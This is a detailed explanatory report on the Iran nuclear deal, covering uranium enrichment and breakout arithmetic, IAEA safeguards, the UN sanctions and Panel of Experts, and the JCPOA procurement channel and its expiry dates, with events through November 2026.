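# The Iran Nuclear Deal: How Imposed Controls Became Agreed Verification, How That Ended, and What It Suggests for AI Chips

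## What was the Iran nuclear deal, and what did it have to verify?

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was an agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close international monitoring. In return, the other parties agreed to end the economic sanctions that they and the UN Security Council had imposed because of the programme. The deal took effect in January 2016. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In October 2025, four months after Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites, Iran declared the agreement over.

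Iran has long denied that it wants a nuclear weapon. Outsiders could not confirm this by looking at its equipment, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. But they could try to establish how much nuclear material Iran had, how far it had processed that material, and whether it had more somewhere else.

### Enriched uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, classes uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high enriched, which a state could use in a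 bomb without enriching it further.

Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. A plant first converts the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns into gas when warmed slightly. A centrifuge spins this gas in a tall, thin cylinder (the rotor) at very high speed inside a vacuum casing. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little, so engineers connect many by pipes into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Iran's basic model is the IR-1. Later models such as the IR-6 do several times as much enrichment work per machine.

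Inspectors set their goals using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For high enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The figure allows for processing losses and differs from a critical mass. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although writers often describe it that way.

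The effort of enrichment is very unevenly spread. Engineers measure it in separative work units. If a plant takes in an amount F of uranium and turns out an amount P of product and an amount W of waste, the work is

P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the material concerned. The table applies this formula to one significant quantity at 90%. It assumes that the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste and feeds partly depleted material back in at the natural level.

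| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do (units) | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 6,100 kg | about 5,400 | none |
| Enriched to 3.67% | about 840 kg | about 1,460 | 73% |
| Enriched to 20% | about 130 kg | about 430 | 92% |
| Enriched to 60% | about 42 kg | about 110 | 98% |

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, 26 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and at 60%, fewer than one. Enrichment removes most of the unwanted atoms at the start, so making ordinary reactor fuel already takes nearly three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

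Plutonium offers a route to a weapon that needs no centrifuges. When uranium-238 in a reactor captures a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which can also be used in weapons. The operator must then chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. Reactors that use heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, can run on natural uranium, so this route does not require enrichment. Iran was building such a reactor at Arak.

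### The bargain

The interim accord of November 2013, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, already provided for "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". Iran would continue enriching uranium, although the Security Council had told it to stop. This made an agreement possible but verification harder, because inspectors would have to count centrifuges, whereas under a complete ban a single working one would prove a breach.

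The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between the E3/EU+3 (the E3 are France, Germany and the United Kingdom) and Iran, sets out the main terms. For ten years Iran would keep no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed for enrichment at Natanz, its main plant. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, and keep all nuclear material out of Fordow, its second plant. It would rebuild the Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, send the used fuel abroad, and do no reprocessing for fifteen years. The IAEA would monitor all of this. In return, the Security Council would terminate seven earlier resolutions, the EU would end its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, and the United States would stop applying many of its own, including those on banking, oil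 and shipping. Relief would begin at the moment the IAEA verified Iran's first steps, so that neither side had to make concessions before the other.

The enrichment limits are easiest to understand in terms of breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to, to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium with the machines and material it has. If an IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, a common outside estimate, then 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, but using the permitted stock, which contains some 200 kg of uranium, would save about 950, so breakout would take roughly a year. With a large enough stock enriched to 60%, the same machines would need about nine days.

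These figures are idealised because they ignore the time needed to rearrange the cascades and cover only the production of enriched gas, which must still be made into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that converting highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, assuming the state has already built the workshops and tested everything else. More importantly, a breakout time covers only the plants that outsiders know about.

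### What inspectors may check

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Every member without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspection of its nuclear material, usually under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares its nuclear material and the buildings that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by counting and measuring the material, taking samples, sealing containers, installing cameras and comparing plants with their submitted designs.

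Such an agreement legally covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but routine inspections take place at sites the state has declared. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that some states with these agreements had undeclared material and activities, and in 1997 its board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must report on much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors also gain wider access, including to places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

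Full ordinary safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so they don't cover ore or most ore concentrate. The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", that *all* of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only where both agreements are in force. Even then, it claims credible assurance, not certainty.

An older rule let a state wait to hand over a new plant's design until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. A revised rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires the state to give notice as soon as it decides to build. In the deal, Iran agreed to follow the revised rule in full and to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, with ratification to come later.

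### Two lists of goods

A state that wants centrifuges must make or buy them, so outsiders can also watch its manufacturing and purchases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that includes all six of Iran's negotiating partners, keeps two export control lists. The IAEA publishes the lists but does not help write them.

Part 1, the trigger list, accompanies the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*. It covers nuclear material, reactors, and equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as a complete gas centrifuge for uranium. It is called the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country.

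Part 2 covers dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also make "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to a fuel-cycle plant outside safeguards, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*. One example is high-strength carbon fibre, which makers of both aircraft and centrifuge rotors buy. Certain vacuum and pressure gauges are also covered because their sensors withstand corrosive gases such as uranium hexafluoride, though ordinary factories use them too.

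Before approving an order for carbon fibre, an official has to find out who the buyer is, what the buyer makes and whether the fibre will stay with the buyer, whereas the purpose of a complete centrifuge is clear from the order itself. The deal created a special procedure for such decisions, called the procurement channel.

### The verification problem

The parties therefore had three things to watch: the plants Iran had declared, any plants it had not declared, and the imported parts that could be used in either.

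Declared plants were the easiest to monitor. Inspectors knew where the plants were, and a breakout time of about a year gave them many chances to notice a change before Iran had enough material for a bomb. But the more closely they watched the enrichment plant at Natanz, the more reason a government seeking a weapon would have had to build a secret plant elsewhere. Iran's record made this a practical worry. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant and a heavy-water plant at Arak, neither of which Iran had declared. In 2009 US President Barack Obama disclosed the plant at Fordow, dug into a mountain near the city of Qom.

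A secret plant would be more dangerous if it started with more highly enriched uranium. The IR-1 machines left at Fordow under the deal stood in cascades of 174. By the formula above, one such cascade would need more than nine years to make a significant quantity from 3.67% uranium, even if Iran could divert the roughly 840 kg it required without being noticed. Starting from 60% uranium, it would need about nine months and 42 kg. Limits on the declared stock therefore also made a hidden plant less useful. Such a plant would still have needed rotors, gauges and fibre, which is why the parties cared about purchases as well as buildings.

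On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when Israel began its attacks. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. It also cannot locate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which it last estimated at 440.9 kg. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. This does not prove that Iran diverted any material, and Iran maintains that it has met its obligations. It refuses access to the damaged sites until its conditions are met and the war has ended for good, according to a deputy foreign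 minister quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

### Timeline

- August 2002: An Iranian opposition group reveals the undeclared sites at Natanz and Arak.
- 2006: Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol; the Security Council orders a halt to enrichment and imposes its first sanctions.
- 24 November 2013: Iran and the six powers sign the interim accord in Geneva.
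- 14 July 2015: The parties conclude the deal; six days later UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorses it.
- 16 January 2016: Implementation Day: the IAEA confirms Iran's first steps and UN sanctions end.
- 8 May 2018: The United States withdraws and begins to restore its own sanctions.
- July 2019: Iran exceeds the limits on its stock and on enrichment.
- February to April 2021: Iran cuts back monitoring, then starts enriching to 60%.
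- June 2025: Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites; inspectors lose access to them.
- August to October 2025: France, Germany and the United Kingdom use the "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions; Iran declares the deal over.
- 28 February 2026: American and Israeli strikes begin a new war and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.
- September 2026: The IAEA's board refers Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.
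- 19 November 2026: The United States and the E3 press Iran at the IAEA to readmit inspectors, as reported by Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

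## What controls were forced on Iran before 2015?

Inspectors had wide access in Iran for more than two years before the Security Council tried to require that access. In October 2003, a year after the exposure of Natanz and Arak, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom flew to Tehran, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. It signed on 18 December. The Iranian parliament never ratified the protocol, so Iran had no legal duty to follow it, but the government applied it anyway.

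The Europeans wanted the suspension to become permanent, while Iran regarded it as a pause during talks. Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant in August 2005 and its enrichment work early in 2006. On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report the country to the Security Council, and within days Iran stopped applying the Protocol.

Inspectors could still measure the nuclear material at Natanz under the ordinary safeguards agreement, but they could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuge parts. They therefore knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed but not how many it had built. By late 2007 the IAEA was reporting that its knowledge of the current programme was diminishing. Iran had granted the wider access as a concession, and withdrew it once it no longer kept the matter out of the Security Council.

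### What the Council demanded

The Security Council can bind every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. States must comply with what the Council "decides", but are generally only being urged to act when it "calls upon" them. Five resolutions set out the demands and the sanctions. Another in 2008 only reaffirmed the demands. From 2011, the Council also passed a resolution each year to extend the mandate of the Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions.

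| Resolution | Adopted | New demands on Iran | New measures for other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006, 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | Suspend enrichment and reprocessing by 31 August | A call to keep useful goods away from the programme |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006, unanimous | Stop heavy-water work; give the IAEA the access it requests | A ban on listed nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes on 10 organisations and 12 people |
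| 1747 | 24 March 2007, unanimous | Export no arms | A ban on buying Iranian arms; asset freezes on 28 more names |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008, 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstaining) | No new suspension; pressure over early design information | A near-total ban on dual-use goods; a call to inspect suspect cargo of two Iranian carriers |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010, 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) | Build no new enrichment plants; apply modified Code 3.1 | A ban on selling heavy weapons; a duty to seize prohibited cargo |

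The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1696* (2006) ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, and asked the IAEA to verify the suspension. The IAEA's board had earlier requested the same suspension. When Iran ignored the deadline, the Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1737 and promised to suspend them for as long as Iran suspended the work. Ending the sanctions permanently was harder because the Council first had to determine that Iran had met every requirement, and any of the five permanent members could veto that determination.

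The Council never ordered Iran to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that normally requires a state's consent. It called upon Iran to act in accordance with the Protocol in 2006 and was still only calling for this in 2010. In Resolution 1737, however, the Council decided that Iran must provide "such access and cooperation as the IAEA requests" to verify the suspension and resolve the open questions. As written, this order went further than the Protocol because it set no limits on the places or people concerned, but it depended on a government that did not accept it. In 2007 the Council imposed an asset freeze on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior defence scientist whom the IAEA had asked to interview and Iran had refused to produce.

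In 2003 Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires early design information about new nuclear plants. In March 2007, after Resolution 1747, it announced a return to the older rule. The Security Council responded in Resolution 1803, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008), that Iran could not change or suspend the modified rule unilaterally. When the Fordow plant came to light in 2009, Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant because it had not brought in any nuclear material. The IAEA rejected this argument. In 2010 the Council explicitly ordered Iran to follow the modified rule and forbade it to build new enrichment plants.

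### What other states had to stop

Most of the UN Security Council's binding measures applied to Iran's suppliers, who were easier to reach than Iran. In Resolution 1737, the Council sorted goods by how closely they were related to nuclear work.

- Most of the trigger list, the items made for nuclear use, was banned outright, including everything for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. The Council exempted equipment for light-water reactors and low-enriched uranium already assembled into fuel for them. This protected the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr.
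- Dual-use items were banned only if the exporting state determined that they would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work.
- Goods on no list at all were banned on the same condition. Export officials call this a catch-all control.

A state that found a listed item harmless and allowed its sale had to obtain the right to verify the item's location and use, and be able to exercise that right. It also had to notify the Council's sanctions committee within ten days and, for nuclear-related goods, the IAEA. The committee could exempt a banned sale in advance, for instance for medical use, if the contract contained end-user guarantees and Iran had promised not to use the item in sensitive work. The procurement channel of the 2015 deal later drew on the same elements of case-by-case approval, end-use verification and a promise by Iran.

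Exporting countries had decided for themselves whether to supply dual-use goods to Iran, so two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same pump. In Resolution 1803, the Security Council removed most of this discretion by banning exports to Iran of everything on the dual-use list, with narrow exceptions for light-water reactors and IAEA technical cooperation. Each state still had to judge when the catch-all control applied to unlisted goods.

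The Council also restricted transport and money. In 2008 it called on states to inspect aircraft and ships of Iran Air Cargo and the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Line at their own airports and seaports, if they had reasonable grounds to suspect banned goods. In 2010 it extended the call to all cargo to and from Iran and required states to seize any banned goods they found. On the high seas, inspectors still needed the consent of the state whose flag the ship flew. States also had to freeze the assets of listed organisations and keep funds from reaching them. The names added in 2007 included Bank Sepah, for its support of the missile industry, and Novin Energy, which had moved money for Iran's atomic energy organisation. Kavoshyar, a subsidiary of the atomic energy organisation, was also added. It had tried to buy glass fibres, vacuum furnaces and laboratory equipment, and listing it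 let exporters recognise the buyer even when an order looked ordinary.

### The committee and the Panel of Experts

The sanctions committee consisted of all fifteen members of the UN Security Council. It asked governments how they were applying the measures, examined alleged violations, ruled on exemptions, could add names and goods to the sanctions lists, and reported to the Council at least every 90 days. It worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision. Much of its business went through a no-objection procedure, under which a proposal passed if no member opposed it in time. In September 2011 the committee's chairman told the Council that it had not met since 24 June and had used this procedure throughout that period.

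The committee had no investigators until 2010, when the Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint a panel of up to eight experts. Salomé Zourabichvili, a former French diplomat who later became president of Georgia, coordinated the panel. Chinese and Russian members signed the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014) alongside Western ones. The experts visited countries that had intercepted goods, examined the items and shipping papers, interviewed officials, and recommended names for the committee to list. They could not search warehouses or compel witnesses to testify, and they learned of most cases only when a government chose to report one.

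The UN Panel of Experts (2011) found that most of the reported violations it had inspected so far involved conventional arms exports from Iran, which Resolution 1747 prohibited. A container of rockets is easier to recognise than a box of valves, so these early findings are a poor measure of how much nuclear equipment was getting through.

### How Iran bought what it needed

Iran had been buying nuclear equipment in secret long before the resolutions. From 1987 it obtained centrifuge drawings and components through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked on his country's bomb. Its IR-1 centrifuge is a copy of a Pakistani design. Iranian engineers then learned to make most of the parts themselves but still had to import some high-grade materials and precision instruments.

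After 2006 the buyers relied on front companies, disguised shipments and indirect payments, and the Panel called this circumvention "wilful and continuing". German prosecutors brought a case over one such purchase. Modern Industries Technique Company (MITEC), which the Council had listed in June 2010, needed special valves for the reactor it was building at Arak. An Iranian middleman with companies in Turkey ordered them through a small group of businessmen in Germany, who told the German export authorities that the customers were in Turkey and Azerbaijan. The goods then went on to Iran. According to the prosecutors, the group delivered 92 German-made valves this way in 2010 and 2011 and arranged for about 850 more from a manufacturer in India. Customs investigators arrested four men in August 2012, and a Hamburg court convicted them the following year.

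The German authorities had a licensing system and knew of the embargo, but the paperwork named a plausible buyer in a country under no sanctions. The right to verify end use did not help, because it applied to authorised sales to Iran and nobody had declared this as one. Law enforcement succeeded in making arrests, but the valves had already gone, so export controls failed to stop this batch.

Most of the nuclear procurement cases that governments sent to the Panel involved goods on neither of the suppliers' lists. The dual-use list covers many products only above a technical threshold. For example, it controls carbon fibre only if the fibre is stiff or strong enough for its weight. A buyer who accepts a slightly weaker fibre, or a less accurate pressure gauge, can order goods that need no licence in most countries. Only the catch-all control then applies, and it requires an official or the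 seller to know or suspect who the real customer is. This gap mattered again after 2015, because the negotiators built the procurement channel mainly around the same two lists.

### Iran's legal objection

Iran never accepted that the resolutions were lawful. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records Iran's representative arguing, in the debate on Resolution 1737, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Iran a right to peaceful nuclear technology and that the Council was punishing it for refusing an "unlawful demand" to give up that right. He said Iran had already suspended enrichment for two years as a temporary measure while the parties looked for a solution. He also said it had fully applied the Additional Protocol for more than two years and accepted over 2,000 person-days of inspection, and that the IAEA had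 reported no evidence of diversion. In 2008 Iran added that its programme threatened nobody and so fell outside the Council's purview.

This last point had some basis in the Charter, because Article 39 provides for the Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists before it imposes measures. In these resolutions the Council mentioned "proliferation risks" and its responsibility for international peace and security, but it did not formally declare such a threat. Defenders of the resolutions reply that the Council made the determination implicitly by acting under Chapter VII, and no court has a general power to overrule it. Article 103 also gives duties under the Charter priority over duties and rights under other treaties. So even if the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects enrichment, the Council could order a state to suspend it.

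The Council based its answer mostly on the facts. Its resolutions reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy and presented the suspension as a way to restore confidence after years of unanswered questions. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. This is compatible with Iran's statement that the IAEA had found no diversion, which concerned only declared material. Several members that voted for sanctions were sympathetic to Iran. Qatar's representative said in 2006 that he did not doubt the sincerity of Iran's intentions, but that other countries needed guarantees from the IAEA.

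Iran's position improved for a time after August 2007, when it agreed on a work plan with the IAEA to settle the outstanding questions. In February 2008, the IAEA's director general reported that Iran's answers were consistent with the agency's findings. Iran declared the file closed, but most Security Council members disagreed because Iran was still enriching uranium and the IAEA was still pursuing documents that pointed to past work on weapons. Indonesia abstained on Resolution 1803, saying that Iran was cooperating and that more sanctions were not the best course. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) reports that Brazil and Turkey voted against new sanctions two years later. They had just persuaded Iran to offer to send some of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel.

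The Council had the stronger legal case. But its ruling could not get inspectors into Iran's workshops while Iran rejected it, and for seven years the IAEA kept reporting that Iran had not suspended enrichment.

### Did the controls slow the programme?

The resolutions did not make Iran stop enriching uranium, and its capacity grew while the sanctions were in force. When the Council adopted Resolution 1737, Iran had 328 centrifuges, in two small cascades in a pilot plant at Natanz. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 at Natanz and Fordow and had produced more than ten tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 5%. It had also begun enriching to nearly 20% in February 2010, four months before the last round of sanctions.

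The controls may still have slowed the programme. The Panel judged in 2011 that sanctions were delaying Iran's nuclear and missile work by constraining its purchases. The best evidence is the type of centrifuge Iran installed. Nearly all the machines installed in 2013 were IR-1s, which are inefficient and break down often, but whose aluminium rotors Iran could make at home. The IR-2m is several times as productive, but its rotor needs carbon fibre. Iran had been working on designs of this kind for about a decade, yet by late 2013 it had installed only about a thousand IR-2m machines and was not enriching uranium in any of them. A shortage of good fibre would explain this, but so would ordinary engineering trouble.

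Other pressures came at the same time. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly wrote, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced about a thousand machines in late 2009 or early 2010. Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012. From 2012, American and European sanctions on oil and banking went far beyond anything the Council had ordered and sharply cut Iran's export income. No one has been able to separate the effect of the procurement controls from that of these other pressures.

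Reports of smuggling are also inconclusive. By 2015 governments had almost stopped reporting new cases to the UN Panel of Experts. The Panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2015) suggested that Iran may have been buying less, or that some states may have been keeping quiet to protect the negotiations. In April 2015 Britain told the Panel that it knew of an active procurement network linked to Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge company whose assets the Security Council had ordered states to freeze in 2006.

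## How were the imposed controls rewritten as agreed ones?

In April 2015, the same month Britain told the Panel about the Kalaye Electric network, Iran and the six powers announced the outline of a deal that would let Iran buy sensitive goods openly. By then the six powers had stopped insisting that Iran end uranium enrichment, and Iran had stopped refusing limits that other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept. Each side had held its earlier position since 2006.

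### From Geneva to Vienna

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in March 2013. That June, Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had promised to repair relations abroad, won Iran's presidential election. In the interim accord of 24 November 2013, Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5% for six months, to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and to install no more centrifuges. It also let inspectors back into the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In return, it received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion and a promise of no new nuclear sanctions. The parties set up a joint commission to deal with problems and extended the accord until the final deal replaced it.

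The negotiators did not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. The text reprinted by the Arms Control Association refers to Iran's "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the treaty, a phrase each side could interpret in its own way. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, announced that the accord recognised enrichment as a right, while the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, said that no such right existed. The talks could continue because the practical limits did not depend on resolving this disagreement.

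After the meeting in Lausanne on 2 April 2015, the US government published its own list of the agreed parameters, and Zarif complained of spin. The list contained the first public mention of a "procurement channel" for Iran's nuclear purchases, but gave no detail about it (Stewart 2016, *The Iranian nuclear procurement channel*).

The details were among the last points the negotiators settled. VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), an account of a panel discussion at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reports that Behzad Saberi, the diplomat who represented Iran in the Procurement Working Group, attributed this to "mutually exclusive principled positions". Judging by the texts, Iran wanted UN sanctions to end on the first day, while the others wanted to keep track of its purchases after years of smuggling. Car plants and petrochemical companies also use many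 of the items on the dual-use list, so any control would affect the industries that Iran expected sanctions relief to help. Neither a ban nor free trade was acceptable to both sides, so they agreed on a permission procedure that Iran would help to run. The closest parallel Stewart gives is the review of Iraq's imports in the 1990s, which the Security Council had imposed after the Gulf War.

Arms and missiles also held up the final talks. Iran, with support from Russia and China, wanted the UN arms restrictions lifted at once, and the United States wanted to keep them. They compromised by keeping the arms restrictions for five more years and the restrictions on missile goods for eight. The six powers and the EU put these terms in their own statement, which the UN Security Council attached to *Resolution 2231* (2015) as Annex B. Under a footnote in the deal, the resolution's provisions are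 not part of the deal. Iran had therefore accepted the procurement channel, which is in the deal itself, but not the missile restrictions. Its leaders said they would ignore the Council's call to stop developing ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

The six powers made larger concessions than tolerating an enrichment plant. They accepted that Iran's programme would grow into a commercial one, and agreed to eventually treat it like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons. They also agreed to a timetable for closing the IAEA's inquiry into past weapons research, with a final assessment due by 15 December 2015. Iran accepted long-term limits on work that the treaty does not forbid, and agreed to seek outside approval for equipment its civilian factories wanted.

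### What changed, control by control

The old resolutions stayed in force until Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. They prohibited some of the help Iran needed to carry out its first steps, so the Council exempted the purchase of Iran's surplus enriched uranium, the alteration of two cascades at Fordow and the redesign of the Arak reactor.

| Matter | Under the old resolutions | From 16 January 2016 |
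|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and dual-use exports to Iran | A ban with narrow exceptions | Sales possible if the Council approves each one in advance |
| Oversight | A sanctions committee of the Council's 15 members | A Joint Commission of eight participants, including Iran, which advises the Council |
| Investigation | A Panel of up to eight experts | No investigating body |
| Additional Protocol | The Council urges Iran to apply it, and Iran refuses | Iran applies it provisionally and promises to seek ratification |
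| Duration | Until the Council decides that Iran has complied | Until fixed dates, 5, 8 and 10 years after October 2015 |

A company that sold a listed item to Iran without permission still broke the rules, but the purpose of reviewing proposed sales changed, and so did what happened if the Security Council did not act. The old committee could exempt a banned item only if the sale would clearly not help Iran's sensitive work. Under Resolution 2231, the Council asked the Joint Commission to look for proposals it could recommend, so that Iran could obtain what its permitted nuclear activities required. A favourable recommendation then took effect unless the Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. For arms and missile goods, by contrast, the Council had to vote in favour, and a permanent member could veto the sale. Stewart thought it unlikely that the Council would ever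 approve one. Both sets of goods formally moved from a ban to case-by-case approval, but for arms the result was still close to a ban.

Exporters still had to secure end-use checks and report each sale, and the exception for light-water reactors continued. In its agreement with the E3/EU+3, Iran made a new general promise to let exporting states check dual-use items and to let the IAEA visit the places where Iran would use trigger-list items.

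The nuclear deal gave Iran a vote on the Joint Commission, which oversaw the agreement. Iran had one vote of eight, the same as each of the six powers and the EU. When the Security Council voted on its first sanctions against Iran in December 2006, Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the UN, sat at the table "without the right to vote" (UN Security Council, 2006). The Commission met at least every three months and took most decisions by consensus. The old sanctions committee had examined only whether states were enforcing sanctions and whether Iran was evading them. The Commission examined the conduct of both sides, so Iran could bring a complaint that the United States or the Europeans had failed to lift their sanctions.

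Iran's vote gave it less power over procurement than it appears. A buyer rarely wants to block its own purchase, and any one of the other six states could hold up a sale by objecting. As Stewart notes, Iran could not override them. Membership did let Iran see who had objected and contest the objection within the Joint Commission. The Commission's recommendations were not final, because the Council kept the power to reject them.

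**Investigation.** Resolution 2231 ended the mandates of the committee and the Panel on Implementation Day, and the Council took over the remaining tasks. Each year it chose one member as "facilitator" (Spain in 2016, Italy in 2017) to oversee the work, with support from UN staff. The Secretary-General reported every six months, and any participant could raise a suspicious purchase in the Joint Commission. But no one had a standing mandate to visit ports, open crates and trace shipping papers, as the Panel had. Stewart warned at the time of a "substantial gap", since the Panel had also helped governments apply the rules. UN staff later examined missile debris in Saudi Arabia at the Saudi government's invitation, and Russia objected that they had no authority to investigate.

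This weakened verification. Governments could still report suspicious shipments, but they now reported to a political body that included Iran's partners, with no independent team to check the claims.

In February 2006, the IAEA's board called on Iran to "ratify promptly and implement in full" the Additional Protocol (NS Energy, 2006), and the UN Security Council later repeated the call without success. In the deal, Iran agreed to notify the IAEA that it would apply the Protocol provisionally from Implementation Day. The Protocol allows provisional application, which gives it legal effect before ratification, whereas Iran's compliance before 2006 had been voluntary.

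Only parliament could ratify, so Rouhani's government promised to seek ratification by October 2023, eight years after the deal came into effect. On the same day, the US administration was to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws that the president had until then only waived. Each government thus delayed the step that would be hardest to reverse until the other was due to take its own.

### The end dates

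A single veto could have kept the old sanctions in place indefinitely, but under Resolution 2231 the remaining measures would lapse on fixed dates without a vote, unless a participant had used snapback. The table combines the deal's dates with the UN's, which are listed in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017).

| Planned date | What was to end |
|---|---|
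| October 2020 | UN restrictions on arms sales; the travel ban |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missile goods; the asset freeze |
| October 2025 | The procurement channel; the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz |
| January 2031 | The limits on enrichment level and stock; the ban on enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2036 | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows |
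| January 2041 | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

The UN's measures could end sooner if the IAEA reached its broader conclusion about Iran. The text did not automatically extend them if the IAEA could not reach that conclusion. The Joint Commission could recommend different dates to the Council, but only by consensus, so any extension by that route needed Iran's agreement.

Critics regarded the expiry of the restrictions as the deal's worst flaw. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the restrictions would expire whether or not Iran had changed its behaviour. Critics argued that Iran could then legally build a large enrichment industry and be weeks from a bomb. Arithmetic supports the estimate of weeks. If Iran replaced its 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges after 2031 with the same number of machines five times as productive, and held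 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, it could produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in a little over three weeks, against about a year under the limits. President Obama conceded in an interview in April 2015 that this breakout time would shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year.

Defenders replied that several commitments had no end date. Iran had promised never to seek nuclear weapons, would remain under ordinary safeguards and modified Code 3.1, and would keep applying the Additional Protocol, which would help inspectors detect a secret plant long after the cap on centrifuges had expired. They also argued that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits, and that a later American president would have the same options as Obama, with ten or fifteen years' more knowledge of the programme. Stewart, who favoured the channel, told the Vienna meeting in 2017 that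 it could help sustain the deal for a decade, but that the parties had to use that time to find a longer-term solution.

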